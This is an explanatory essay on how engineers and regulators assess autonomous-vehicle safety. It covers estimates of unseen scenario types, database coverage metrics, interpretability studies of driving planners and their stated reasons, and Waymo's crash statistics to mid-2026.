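These examples work only in hindsight, because nobody can fill in the bottom row in advance. Engineers try to shrink area 3. When test driving reveals an unknown hazard, the hazard moves to area 2, and a redesign or a narrower operating domain can then make it harmless. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that engineers must evaluate the known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.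 Area 3 need not be empty, because the risk depends on how often its scenarios occur and how severe the harm is.

But the standard provides no measure of how large area 3 is. Instead, it suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures, according to the review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticises industry standards more generally for concentrating on specifically identified hazards.

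### The chance that the next encounter is new

Statisticians have a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. I. J. Good published it in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing, and ecologists use similar methods to estimate how many species a survey has overlooked. If a log contains *n* encounters, and *n*₁ types of encounter appear in it exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about

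*p*₀ ≈ *n*₁/*n*

Suppose a company has logged 5,000 safety-relevant encounters with people crossing, and 40 types of encounter appear only once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 40/5,000, or 0.8%.

An encounter picked at random from the log is of a type missing from the other 4,999 only if that type is one of the 40 that occurred once. The chance of that is 40 in 5,000. The estimate works because the next encounter on the road has almost the same chance of being a type not in the log, provided that it comes from the same traffic.

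That condition is hard to meet. A log from summer afternoons can't support an estimate for winter nights, and encounters that engineers staged or invented can't be counted. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that most image collections fail a similar condition, because their makers decide which categories to include and then gather whatever pictures are convenient. Adding more pictures in the same way doesn't make the collection a random sample. They consider a hospital's X-rays for a whole year a better case, if X-rays change little from year to year. A fleet's log of every encounter in one city for a year is more like the X-rays than the image collections, but it is of little use for estimates about another city.

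The estimate also does not determine how many types are missing. The 0.8% might consist of 80 types that each occur once in 10,000 encounters, or of 8,000 types that each occur once in a million. More logging would soon reveal most of the 80 but hardly any of the 8,000.

Engineers also learn little about how the car handles a type of encounter from a single example. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the method to types that have appeared fewer than a chosen number of times. If the reviewer wants at least 20 examples of each type, the share of encounters with too little data will be larger than 0.8%.

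### How the definition of a type changes the answer

Defining types too broadly or too narrowly makes the estimate useless, even when the calculation is correct. If the company treats every person crossing as the same type, its log contains one type, seen 5,000 times, and the estimate is zero. If it instead distinguishes people by their exact speed, position and clothing, every encounter is unique and the estimate is 100%.

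A useful definition separates encounters that the car might handle differently. Pedestrians in navy and black coats probably don't need separate types, but a pedestrian who is walking and one in a wheelchair might. The definition also depends on what the log records. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a 2021 literature review, treats the coverage of methods that group scenarios by computer as limited by the list of features they start from. If no field records what people are carrying, the log records the two people with the sofa as two adults crossing, a type it already contains.

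### Newness is not danger

The claim about people crossing allows fewer than one injury per million encounters. If 0.8% of encounters are of types missing from the log, that is about 8,000 in every million. So even if the car never injures anyone in a familiar situation, the claim holds only if the car injures someone in fewer than about one in 8,000 unfamiliar ones.

The car could meet that limit. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a rare case need not be difficult, even if it was missing during development. A car that yields to a man in a dinosaur costume has met a new type without danger. Familiar types can also be dangerous. Driving logs already contain children stepping out from behind parked vans, so a car could have a new-type rate close to zero and still hit too many children.

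### Measuring how well a database covers the domain

Companies and research institutes store recorded scenarios in databases, from which testers choose their tests. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, propose several measures of how much such a database covers. One uses tags, which are labels such as "dark" or "child". For *L* tags and *C* categories of scenario, with at least *n* examples wanted of each combination, coverage is

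(1/(*nLC*)) Σ min(*n*, *N*)

where *N* is the number of examples of each combination, and the sum runs over all the combinations.

Suppose the categories are crossing at a crosswalk and crossing elsewhere, the tags are "dark" and "child", and the tester wants ten examples of each pairing of category and tag. The database contains 400 crosswalk scenarios in the dark and 60 with children. Elsewhere, it has 25 in the dark and 4 with children. Coverage is (10 + 10 + 10 + 4)/40 = 85%. Scenarios beyond the first ten in a pairing don't raise the score, so the tester can see that the database needs more scenarios with children crossing away from crosswalks. However, six more of these would bring coverage to 100% even if they all took place in daylight, because the formula counts each tag separately.

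Other measures show how much of the original recordings the scenarios describe. De Gelder and colleagues used drone footage from six places on German motorways and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. At least one scenario was taking place at about 75% of the recorded moments. In the rest, there was no other vehicle, or none that matched a category. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100%.

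That is a sensible addition, but it shows how easily the score can rise without any new driving. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories, "on a motorway" and "not on a motorway", would also cover every moment while leaving out important information. Their measure based on road users is harder to satisfy with such broad categories. It gave full coverage for vehicles within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, but much less when they included vehicles behind, which exposed a gap in the categories. None of these measures can detect a pedestrian missing from the recordings, and the researchers leave open what score would be sufficient.

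Another approach is to calculate how large a database must be to contain every type. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes earlier work that treats this as drawing balls from an urn. If a type occurs once in 10,000 encounters, a company needs about 30,000 encounters for a 95% chance of recording it at least once. If there are 100 such types, it needs about 76,000 for the same chance of recording them all. The calculation is useful for planning, but the analyst has to assume how rare the missing types are. The paper also criticises tag-based methods because they cannot detect a scenario that none of the tags describes.

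### What a manufacturer should foresee

The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires that the system not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) define a scenario as reasonably foreseeable if drivers encounter it more often than a chosen rate per hour.

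The data cover 63 hours of driving by 20 people on a fixed route, during which the vehicle in front braked 1,300 times, or 20.6 times an hour. If the limit is one unforeseeable scenario in ten hours, the foreseeable range must contain 1 − 0.1/20.6 = 99.5% of these events. The table gives the hardest average braking that counts as foreseeable, in m/s², for two limits and two statistical methods.

| Method | One in 10 hours | One in 100 hours |
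| --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth curve through all the data | 3.01 | 5.41 |
| Curve through the hardest tenth of the data | 2.34 | 3.36 |

The result depends heavily on both choices, and the right-hand column extrapolates beyond the 63 hours of recordings. An emergency stop averaging 6 m/s² falls outside all four ranges, even though driving instructors would expect a learner to be ready for one. The figures come from a demonstration, not a proposed regulation, but they show that "foreseeable" can exclude ordinary dangers if the threshold is too high.

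Even one event in 100 hours is frequent for a fleet. A thousand cars that each drive ten hours a day would meet 100 such events daily. If the claim about people crossing excluded unforeseeable collisions, a manufacturer could leave out the sofa because it is rare, and such exclusions could add up to a large total.

### The unknown part of residual risk

Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, propose linking Europe's scenario databases so that testers can search them as one. They consider the number of possible scenarios virtually infinite and think only collaboration can provide enough rare ones. The project building this network runs until 2027 and is also developing measures of coverage and of how representative the scenarios are.

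They would then estimate risk by multiplying how often each scenario occurs by how likely the car is to crash in it and how serious the consequences are, and adding up the results. In the van example, once per million km someone steps out without looking, and the car hits one in ten of these people. If half of the collisions cause an injury, this scenario contributes one injury per 20 million km. A scenario that isn't in any database contributes nothing to the sum, so the analyst has to add a separate term for unknown types, which is their share of encounters multiplied by the chance of injury in them. Importance sampling reduces the computation needed for the known terms but doesn't provide the term for unknown types.

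Road testing includes unknown types automatically, if the test routes resemble the roads where the car will operate. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, start from a formula in ISO 21448 for the distance a car must drive without a harmful event:

distance = −ln(*α*)/*A*

Here *A* is the highest acceptable rate of harm, and *α* is the accepted chance that a car exactly at that rate passes by luck. For one injury per 10 million km and *α* = 5%, the car must drive 30 million km without an injury. If an injury occurs before then, the car fails, and the company may not extend the test until the average looks better.

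Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the amount of test driving needed. One of the best rated is to count dangerous behaviour instead of harm. If one in 100 failures to yield injures somebody, the car can be allowed to fail to yield once per 100,000 km, and 300,000 km without such a failure would be enough to show that it meets this limit. The saving depends on the figure of one in 100, which might not hold for types of dangerous behaviour nobody has seen. Driving on routes chosen for their many difficult situations scored badly on validity. The researchers acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, but they found that every approach had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace road testing.

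### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks that finding and fixing unknown hazards one at a time may never make a car safe enough. His *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) compares two imaginary cars that each have an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles. Engineers test each car for a billion miles and fix every type of surprise they find.

| | 100 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
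| --- | --- | --- |
| Each type occurs once per | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Types found | Almost certainly all | About 1% |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long, as hardly any types remain | 1.01 million miles |

The engineers working on the car with 100,000 types fix about 1,000 problems and improve it by 1%. Such a distribution is called heavy-tailed because its many rare events together make up a large share of the total. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that if real traffic is like this, finding enough of area 3 may be too expensive to be feasible.

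The same test can show which case applies. If there are 100 types of surprise, each appears about ten times, whereas if there are 100,000, about 990 of the types found appear only once. The difference is visible much earlier. After 100 million miles and about 100 surprises, roughly 37 types would have appeared once in the first case and nearly 100 in the second. Koopman's two cars are deliberate extremes, and a real car probably has a mixture of common and rare surprises.

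Chen and colleagues found that drivers make extreme movements far more often than a bell curve predicts. This finding concerns the size of a known quantity, so it is not evidence for Koopman's view. Their formula for these movements needs only one or two parameters, so analysts can extrapolate to harder braking than they have recorded. Analysts have no such formula for types of event that nobody has thought of.

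In a more recent article, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that ordinary things can form unfamiliar combinations. For example, a car should respond differently to a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign than to a construction worker holding one. He thinks the industry has in effect conceded the point by relying on remote human assistants, who can help only if the car recognises that it needs them.

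### How far a fix carries over

The main reply is that a car may generalise, which means using what it learned in some situations to handle others it has never met. Tech Brew (2026) quotes Ed Olson, head of the self-driving company May Mobility, on the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. A car doesn't need to have trained on disco balls if it recognises a person, or just a large object moving at walking pace, and keeps enough distance to stop.

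Koopman's calculation assumes that each fix cures exactly one type. If related types share a cause, one fix may cure many of them. Dividing his 100,000 types into equal groups that share a fix gives these results after the same billion miles:

| Types cured by each fix | Distance between surprises afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.01 million miles |
| 10 | 1.1 million miles |
| 100 | 2.7 million miles |
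| 1,000 | Very long, as hardly any groups remain |

If each fix covers 1,000 types, the calculation becomes identical to the case with 100 types. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far improvements carry over to other types, and modest generalisation isn't enough. Koopman doubts that training always fixes even the type it targets, and cites Waymo's trouble with school buses. But he thinks people generalise well. He once slowed for a dog in the road and a person beside it because something felt risky. He noticed only on a closer look that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a leash he hadn't seen.

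To find out whether the car handles new types of encounter as well as familiar ones, companies could record how it behaves the first time it meets each new type, before engineers train on it. Injuries are too rare for this comparison, but companies could count a milder failure, such as passing too close to a person at speed. Of the next 100,000 encounters, about 800 will be of new types. If the car passes too close in 0.1% of familiar encounters and generalises well, it should do so about once in those 800. Forty failures would show that it copes far worse with new situations.

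Engineers could also hold back some types of scenario during training. If they train the car on people carrying sofas and ladders, and it also improves with the held-back types, such as people carrying doors and mattresses, the fix has generalized. Someone outside the training team should choose which types to hold back, since the engineers may unintentionally pick ones that closely resemble the training data.

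### Signs that coverage is overstated

A reviewer can begin by plotting the number of new types in each successive thousand encounters. If the rate isn't falling, the log is still far from complete, whatever the coverage score. A falling rate is better evidence that the log is nearly complete, but only if people are still looking for new types. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a post on Koopman's blog, recommends investigating near misses and odd behaviour even when no harm resulted. It also warns that a rising rate can mean that the car has got worse or that its surroundings have changed.

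A reviewer can check the 0.8% estimate against the next 1,000 encounters. About eight of them should be of types missing from the first 5,000. If there are 30, the first log probably didn't represent the traffic, or someone has changed how they sort encounters into types.

Defining types after seeing the data is a more serious warning sign. Suppose the company finds 40 types that appear once and then merges 30 of them with common types, for example by filing the people with the sofa under "group of pedestrians". The estimate falls from 0.8% to 0.2%, even though the company has done no more driving and hasn't changed the car. There can be good reasons to merge types, so the reviewer should ask for the definitions from before logging began and recalculate the estimate with them. It also helps to have someone who hasn't seen the company's labels sort a sample of the original video, including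 stretches where the car's software detected nobody.

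## Inspecting how the driving model decides

A reviewer can use the log to estimate how often the car will meet something new, but to predict what it will do then, she needs to know why it behaves as it does in the cases she has seen. Doshi-Velez and Kim had this use of explanations in mind. If the car brakes because of the person and not the painted stripes, she has some reason to expect it to brake for the two people with the sofa.

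An explanation supports a claim about the whole operational design domain only if it establishes four things. For people crossing the road, they are:

1. The model represents the person. Something inside it changes when she is there, and doesn't change in the same way for a lamp post.
2. The representation drives the action. If engineers suppress it, the car brakes later or not at all.
3. Both of these hold across the domain, including at dusk, in rain and away from crosswalks.
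4. Nothing else overrides the braking, such as a strong tendency to keep to the current speed.

The first is the easiest to establish, but it is of little use on its own, because a network can contain a good signal for pedestrians that barely affects the car's path.

### A planner that decides through named concepts

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) tried to guarantee the second condition by changing the network itself. They worked with a planner from the robotaxi company Motional. The planner receives a list of objects that the perception stage has detected and generates 146 possible paths. It turns each path and its surroundings into a set of numbers, which a final layer uses to score how closely the path resembles human driving. The car takes the path with the highest score.

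The researchers replaced the final layer with two small networks, which they call the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. The first network turns the numbers into scores for eight or ten named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second ranks the paths using only these scores. The researchers trained the two networks to match human labels for the concepts and to choose the same paths as the original planner. They left the rest of the planner unchanged. In simulation, the new version's driving performance differed from the original's by less than 1%.

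The second network receives only the concept scores, so those scores determine the path. But each score is a number that can carry more information than its label suggests. MIT News describes this problem, known as information leakage, in which a model that is meant to decide using named concepts also uses other things it has learned. The accuracy figures suggest that this happened here. On scenes kept out of training, CW-Net was right on average only 23% of the time when it reported a concept. Ten labels that are wrong this often could hardly reproduce the original planner's choices, so the scores probably contain details that the labels leave out.

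### Three surprises on a test track

The team then put CW-Net on a real car with a safety driver, who could see the concept scores on a screen. Three unplanned things happened.

The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. The driver had assumed the cone was the reason, but when the team removed it, the car still stopped in the same place.

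The car also kept stopping just before a passenger pickup zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the screen indicated that it was the parked cars nearby. The team was using a variant of CW-Net in which the concept scores had no influence on the path, so the explanation on the screen could have been wrong. The evidence for it is that when the driver steered the car further away from the parked cars by hand, the score for being close to another vehicle fell and the car drove on.

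The third surprise was that the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% even though the car reliably stopped for a cyclist. An examiner watching from the kerb would have passed the car. The team later found that the perception stage had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not configured to take cyclists as an input. The planner was choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate backup system braked because a collision was imminent. Before the team found this, the driver had noticed the low score and begun to engage self-driving at lower speeds.

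The backup system can override the planner, so explaining the planner's decisions does not fully explain how the car behaves. In this case the backup worked well. A car with a dependable backup might meet a limit on injuries even if its planner ignores cyclists altogether, although it would then have one layer of protection instead of two.

Kenny and colleagues argue that concepts with low accuracy are often the most useful, because they can expose something the planner fails to distinguish. That was true of the cyclist. But a low score can also mean that the concept network never learned to find information the planner has, and the team had to examine the planner's inputs to determine which explanation was correct. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, adds that the planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps, so its faults are not evidence about Motional's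 current robotaxis.

### Why prediction is a fair test

People can find an explanation clear and satisfying even if it is false. Asking them to predict the car's behaviour is a better test, because a prediction can turn out wrong. Someone who believes that the cone stops the car will predict that it drives on once the cone is gone, and one test drive will prove her wrong. A reviewer also needs an explanation that lets her predict what the car will do in cases nobody has tested.

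The questions have to be ones that someone with a wrong account of the car would answer differently from someone with a right one. If a backup system stops the car for cyclists, someone who thinks that the planner responds to cyclists and someone who knows that it doesn't will both predict that the car stops. They would disagree about what happens if the backup system fails.

Kenny and colleagues showed recordings of the three track cases to nine Motional drivers and engineers and to 30 members of the public. Each person chose between two reasons for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something changed, first without the concept scores and then with them. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others moved towards the correct reason, and people whose understanding improved also tended to predict better.

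A second study used video from public roads in Las Vegas. Of 99 participants, 51 saw the concept scores and 48 saw only speed and steering data. After each clip, both groups answered questions about what the car was detecting, why it was acting as it did, and what it would do if the scene were different. The table gives the differences between the groups in standard deviations, where 1 is a large difference.

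| Question | Surprising events | Ordinary events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the car taking in? | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Why is it doing that? | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| What would it do if…? | 0.61 | −0.14 |

Only the differences for surprising events were statistically significant. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.61 means the average person with explanations predicted better than about 73% of those without. Given the margin of error, the true figure could be from 58% to 84%.

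This is one of the few tests of explanations from a real driving system, and the gain is useful for a safety driver who must be ready to take over. It is weaker evidence about prediction in new situations. For safety reasons, a human drove the car in Las Vegas while CW-Net ran in the background, and the researchers picked moments that resembled faults they already knew from the track, so nobody had to predict a kind of failure the team had not yet seen. Even a large gain in answering such questions would be far too coarse a measure to establish a rate of one injury per million encounters.

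### Finding features without naming them first

CW-Net can only report concepts that somebody has named and labelled in advance. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers first extract recurring patterns from inside a network and then find out what the patterns stand for.

At any moment, a network's internal state is a long list of numbers. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built and examined a small driving model in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. In that model, the list that determines the car's path has 384 numbers. A common view is that these numbers are hard to interpret because a single one can respond to several unrelated things, such as red lights and parked lorries.

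A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that converts the 384 numbers into the strengths of a set of features (also 384 here) and then approximately reconstructs the original numbers from them. For each scene, it uses only 24 features and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the network until the reconstruction is close to the original. Because so few features are available for each scene, the reconstruction is most accurate when each feature captures a pattern that recurs in many scenes, such as waiting to turn left. Training uses no labels, so researchers interpret a feature by looking at the scenes in which it is strongest, and then test their interpretation by changing the scene or the feature.

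The driving model receives one front-camera image, the car's motion over the past four seconds and a route instruction (straight, left or right). It proposes 50 paths and picks the one it predicts is closest to what the human driver did. Gagvani and colleagues found four groups of features that tend to be active together. Two corresponded to driving straight, one slowly and one fast, and the other two to left and right turns. They could identify the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy from the most active group alone.

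That is good evidence that the method finds real structure, but the structure was already known, because the route instruction and the car's recent speed are both inputs to the model. A reviewer of the claim about people crossing needs to know what the model extracts from the camera images.

To find out, the researchers ran 9,000 images through the model, each with all three route instructions and with two histories, one of standing still and one of driving at about 6 metres per second. They then divided the variation in the features among the inputs:

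| Source of the variation | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Route instruction | 26.1% |
| Recent motion | 24.0% |
| Route and motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Camera image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with route, motion or both | 18.5% |

About two-thirds of the variation has nothing to do with what is in front of the car. The model may still respond to pedestrians, because most images contain nobody in the way, and a feature that decides whether the car brakes for a person could account for very little of the total. The shares also depend on the settings, and they differ greatly between standing still and driving. But the figures are consistent with a known risk. Gagvani and colleagues cite earlier work in which models scored well on recorded drives using little more than the car's past motion. A model that has learned to carry on as before will usually be right, but it will be wrong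 when somebody steps in front of the car.

### Editing the scene and changing the feature

The team also edited the camera images while keeping the route and the motion fixed. In one scene they turned green lights red, and the model's path changed from driving on to a full stop. In another they added a stop sign, and the path became shorter. They made 193 edits that turned green lights red, 46 that added a stop sign and 145 that added a pedestrian. Because only the image had changed, any change in the features had to come from the edit. However, the image editor sometimes altered other things, as when it added a stop sign but also deleted some parked cars.

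An edit shows that a feature responds to something in the scene. To see whether the feature also affects the driving, the researchers increased its strength by hand and reran the rest of the model, a method they call steering. Strengthening feature 137 increased braking in every scene they tried.

The first two conditions require a single feature both to respond to the pedestrian and to cause the braking. The evidence for this is thin. For the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, the researchers compared the response to the edit with the effect on braking. The two were related as expected in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The correlation was 0.172, so the size of a feature's response accounts for only about 3% of the differences in its effect on braking. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some features respond to the scene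 without a clear corresponding effect on braking. The model also only proposed paths for recorded scenes and did not drive a real or simulated car.

### Driving models that write down their reasons

Some newer driving models produce written explanations. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a sentence such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red", then output a path for the next few seconds. In an example from *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model writes a correct reason at an all-way stop and gives way to the vehicles that entered the junction first. These explanations are tempting evidence for a reviewer because they use the words she would use herself.

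A driving model can produce its written explanation and its planned path separately from the same camera features. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, warns that the explanation may then justify the action after the fact without having determined it. A reviewer has to check whether the explanation is true of the scene, whether the car does what the explanation says, and whether the explanation affects what the car does.

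In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked the first two by hand, using 150 sentences and paths that Alpamayo 1.5 produced in a simulator built from real drives. They judged 50 of the sentences unreliable, and 43 of those relied on something the camera images didn't support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. Sentences about keeping in lane were mostly sound, but only three of the eight about yielding were. The car's path contradicted or departed from 26 of the 100 reliable sentences. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. The sample was chosen for variety rather than to represent typical traffic, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving. One person also did most of the labelling.

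In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested how much a driving model's stated reason affects its path. They rewrote the reason, for example from nudging left to nudging right, fed it back in, and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording and compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

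In Alpamayo 1.5, reversing the decision moved the path by 0.64 metres on average, about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with dots usually mattered more than changing its meaning. When the researchers told ORION to do the opposite of what it had written, the path moved no more than after a harmless rewording. Yu and colleagues cite another benchmark, VLADriveBench, in which the text also influenced Alpamayo 1.5's driving but not ORION's.

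A car can drive well even if the sentence has little influence on its actions. If somebody rewrites the sentence to say that the road is clear while the camera shows a pedestrian, the car should rely on the camera and brake. But then the sentence didn't cause the braking, and a reviewer can't use it to predict when the car will brake again.

Manalu and colleagues also found that Alpamayo 1.5 ended up on the side it had named, left or right, in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. The way they measured direction may explain part of this. They judged it by where the path ended relative to the car, and on a road that bends right, a car that nudges left within its lane still ends up to the right. Yu and colleagues had the same problem and measured paths relative to the lane instead. They found 74% agreement, but for different scenes and only for reliable sentences, so their result doesn't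 show how much of the mismatch that Manalu and colleagues found is real.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object that the model had named. The model's new sentences no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging, but its new path did not always match the new sentence. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers about causes with how they drive when a question changes the scene. The models that gave better answers did not tend to produce better paths.

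### What inspection could establish about pedestrians

None of these studies establishes all four conditions for people crossing the road, but together they suggest how a company could try. Engineers would first look for features that respond to pedestrians, and edit scenes to find out what those features depend on. For example, they could remove only the painted stripes, remove only the person, or show the person carrying a sofa.

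Chembu and colleagues would call a pedestrian waiting beside a crosswalk "dormant", because she doesn't affect the car now but would if she stepped out. Engineers can edit the scene to move her one step into the road and check that both the feature and the path change. Moving a parked car that has no bearing on the drive should leave both nearly unchanged.

Next, engineers would suppress the feature and see whether the car still brakes. If it doesn't, the feature is necessary for braking in that scene. If it does, something else is causing the braking, perhaps a backup system or another feature that responds to the stripes. They would also give the model a route instruction or a speed that favours driving on, to see whether either can prevent the braking.

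The third condition is the hardest because, once again, engineers can't list every scenario. If they add a pedestrian to 300 scenes drawn at random from the city's streets and the model responds correctly in all of them, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing by this method alone that the model fails in fewer than one encounter per million would take about 3 million edited scenes without a failure.

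One advantage of inspection over counting passes and failures is that engineers can see a feature weaken before the car fails. If the pedestrian feature has a strength of 5 in daylight and 2 at dusk, and the car doesn't brake for pedestrians when the strength is below 1.5, the car passes the dusk test only narrowly. The engineers then know to test the car at dusk in rain.

### Good features and hidden bad ones

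Finding a feature that detects pedestrians reliably doesn't show that the model has no harmful features. Another feature might respond to reflections on a wet road and cancel the braking, and this failure would appear only on certain wet streets at certain times of day.

Such features would also be active in few scenes, which makes them the hardest for these methods to analyse. When Gagvani and colleagues grouped their 384 features, they set aside 125 that were active in less than 0.5% of scenes, because these had too few examples to analyse. That is reasonable for finding broad patterns, but a feature for people carrying furniture would probably be among the 125. Some information may also not be captured by any feature, because the autoencoder reconstructs the original numbers only approximately. Ruling out every harmful feature would require formally verifying the whole network, which nobody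 has done for an end-to-end driving model.

Defenders of inspection can reply that it shows testers where failures are likely. Motional's team removed the cone because of the concept scores, and the driver learned from them about the problem with cyclists. Kenny makes this case in MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, describing real-time explanations as feedback for testing the system during deployment. Inspection also helps with rare-event simulation, where the tester has to know which dangers to make more common. If inspection suggests that the pedestrian feature is weak in front of white lorries, the tester can put a white lorry in every tenth run.

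The reply is convincing, but it gives inspection a smaller role than proving a general property. Tests can confirm the faults that inspection finds, but a result of no faults is hard to interpret. A company could measure how strong this evidence is by planting faults. It could train ten copies of the model, each to ignore pedestrians in some unusual circumstance, and ask a team that doesn't know the circumstances to find them. If the team finds only three of the ten, then finding nothing wrong with the real model is weak evidence that it has no such faults.

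### Explanations in the rules

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) argues that driving systems should be able to explain their actions, both to confirm that they are safe and to help people investigate crashes. Tomov thinks technology like CW-Net could become a requirement as regulators ask for more transparency, though his company helped develop CW-Net.

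Britain left explainability out of its draft safety principles and plans to address it elsewhere in the rules. The omission is consistent with the principles, which are based on behaviour an examiner can observe. But an examiner who watched Motional's test car stop for the cyclist would have seen nothing wrong. Regulators could close this gap without settling how to explain a neural network, by requiring companies to record whether the planner or the backup system applied the brakes for every stop in an approval test.

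## Measuring safety on the road

A crash rate measures the combined safety of the planner, the backup system, the cameras, the brakes and the staff who advise the car remotely, so the analyst doesn't need to know how these parts interact or which one prevented a crash. The analyst doesn't need a list of scenarios either, because a fleet that drives long enough in a city encounters pedestrians in dark coats, children behind vans and people carrying sofas about as often as they occur there. The analyst counts the injuries and divides by the distance driven, which has to be very long because injuries are rare.

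### Three divided by the rate

Suppose harmful events happen independently of one another, at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). An analyst who accepts a 5% chance of being fooled by luck sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for the distance:

*n* = −ln(0.05)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

Under the ISO 21448 formula, with the accepted chance fixed at 5%, a car must drive about three times the average distance between events without having one.

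Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 435 million miles. The 8.8 billion miles that the Law Commissions cited is the distance needed to measure the death rate to within 20%, which requires observing about 96 deaths.

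According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the human death rate has stayed at around 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, so the requirement today is between 214 and 272 million miles. The distance that driverless cars have covered, however, has grown.

The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor comparison for a robotaxi. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, gives figures for the areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024. Away from freeways, human drivers in those areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

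### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo's latest figures, published on 24 September 2026, run to the end of June. By then its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human behind the wheel) in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo publishes the totals as percentages and differences, and the counts in the first three rows can be calculated from these.

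| Crashes with | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | −82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, and the same cars on the same streets might by chance have had one or six. An exact Poisson interval gives the range of long-run averages that fit the count, which for three crashes is 0.6 to 8.8. If the average were 0.6, three or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. If it were 8.8, three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Compared with a benchmark of 58, this range corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

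The figures for single cities are less certain. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction, but average human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles, and there is about a 15% chance that they would have had none.

The count of three could also rise. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and it marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. Three more serious crashes would lower the overall reduction from 95% to 90%.

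We can check the claim about people crossing against the pedestrian figures. The illustrative limit was one injury per 10 million km, which would allow about 43 injuries over the roughly 437 million km that Waymo's cars drove. The cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, with an exact interval of 2.8 to 14.4. Even at the upper end, the rate is one per 30 million km, about a third of the limit.

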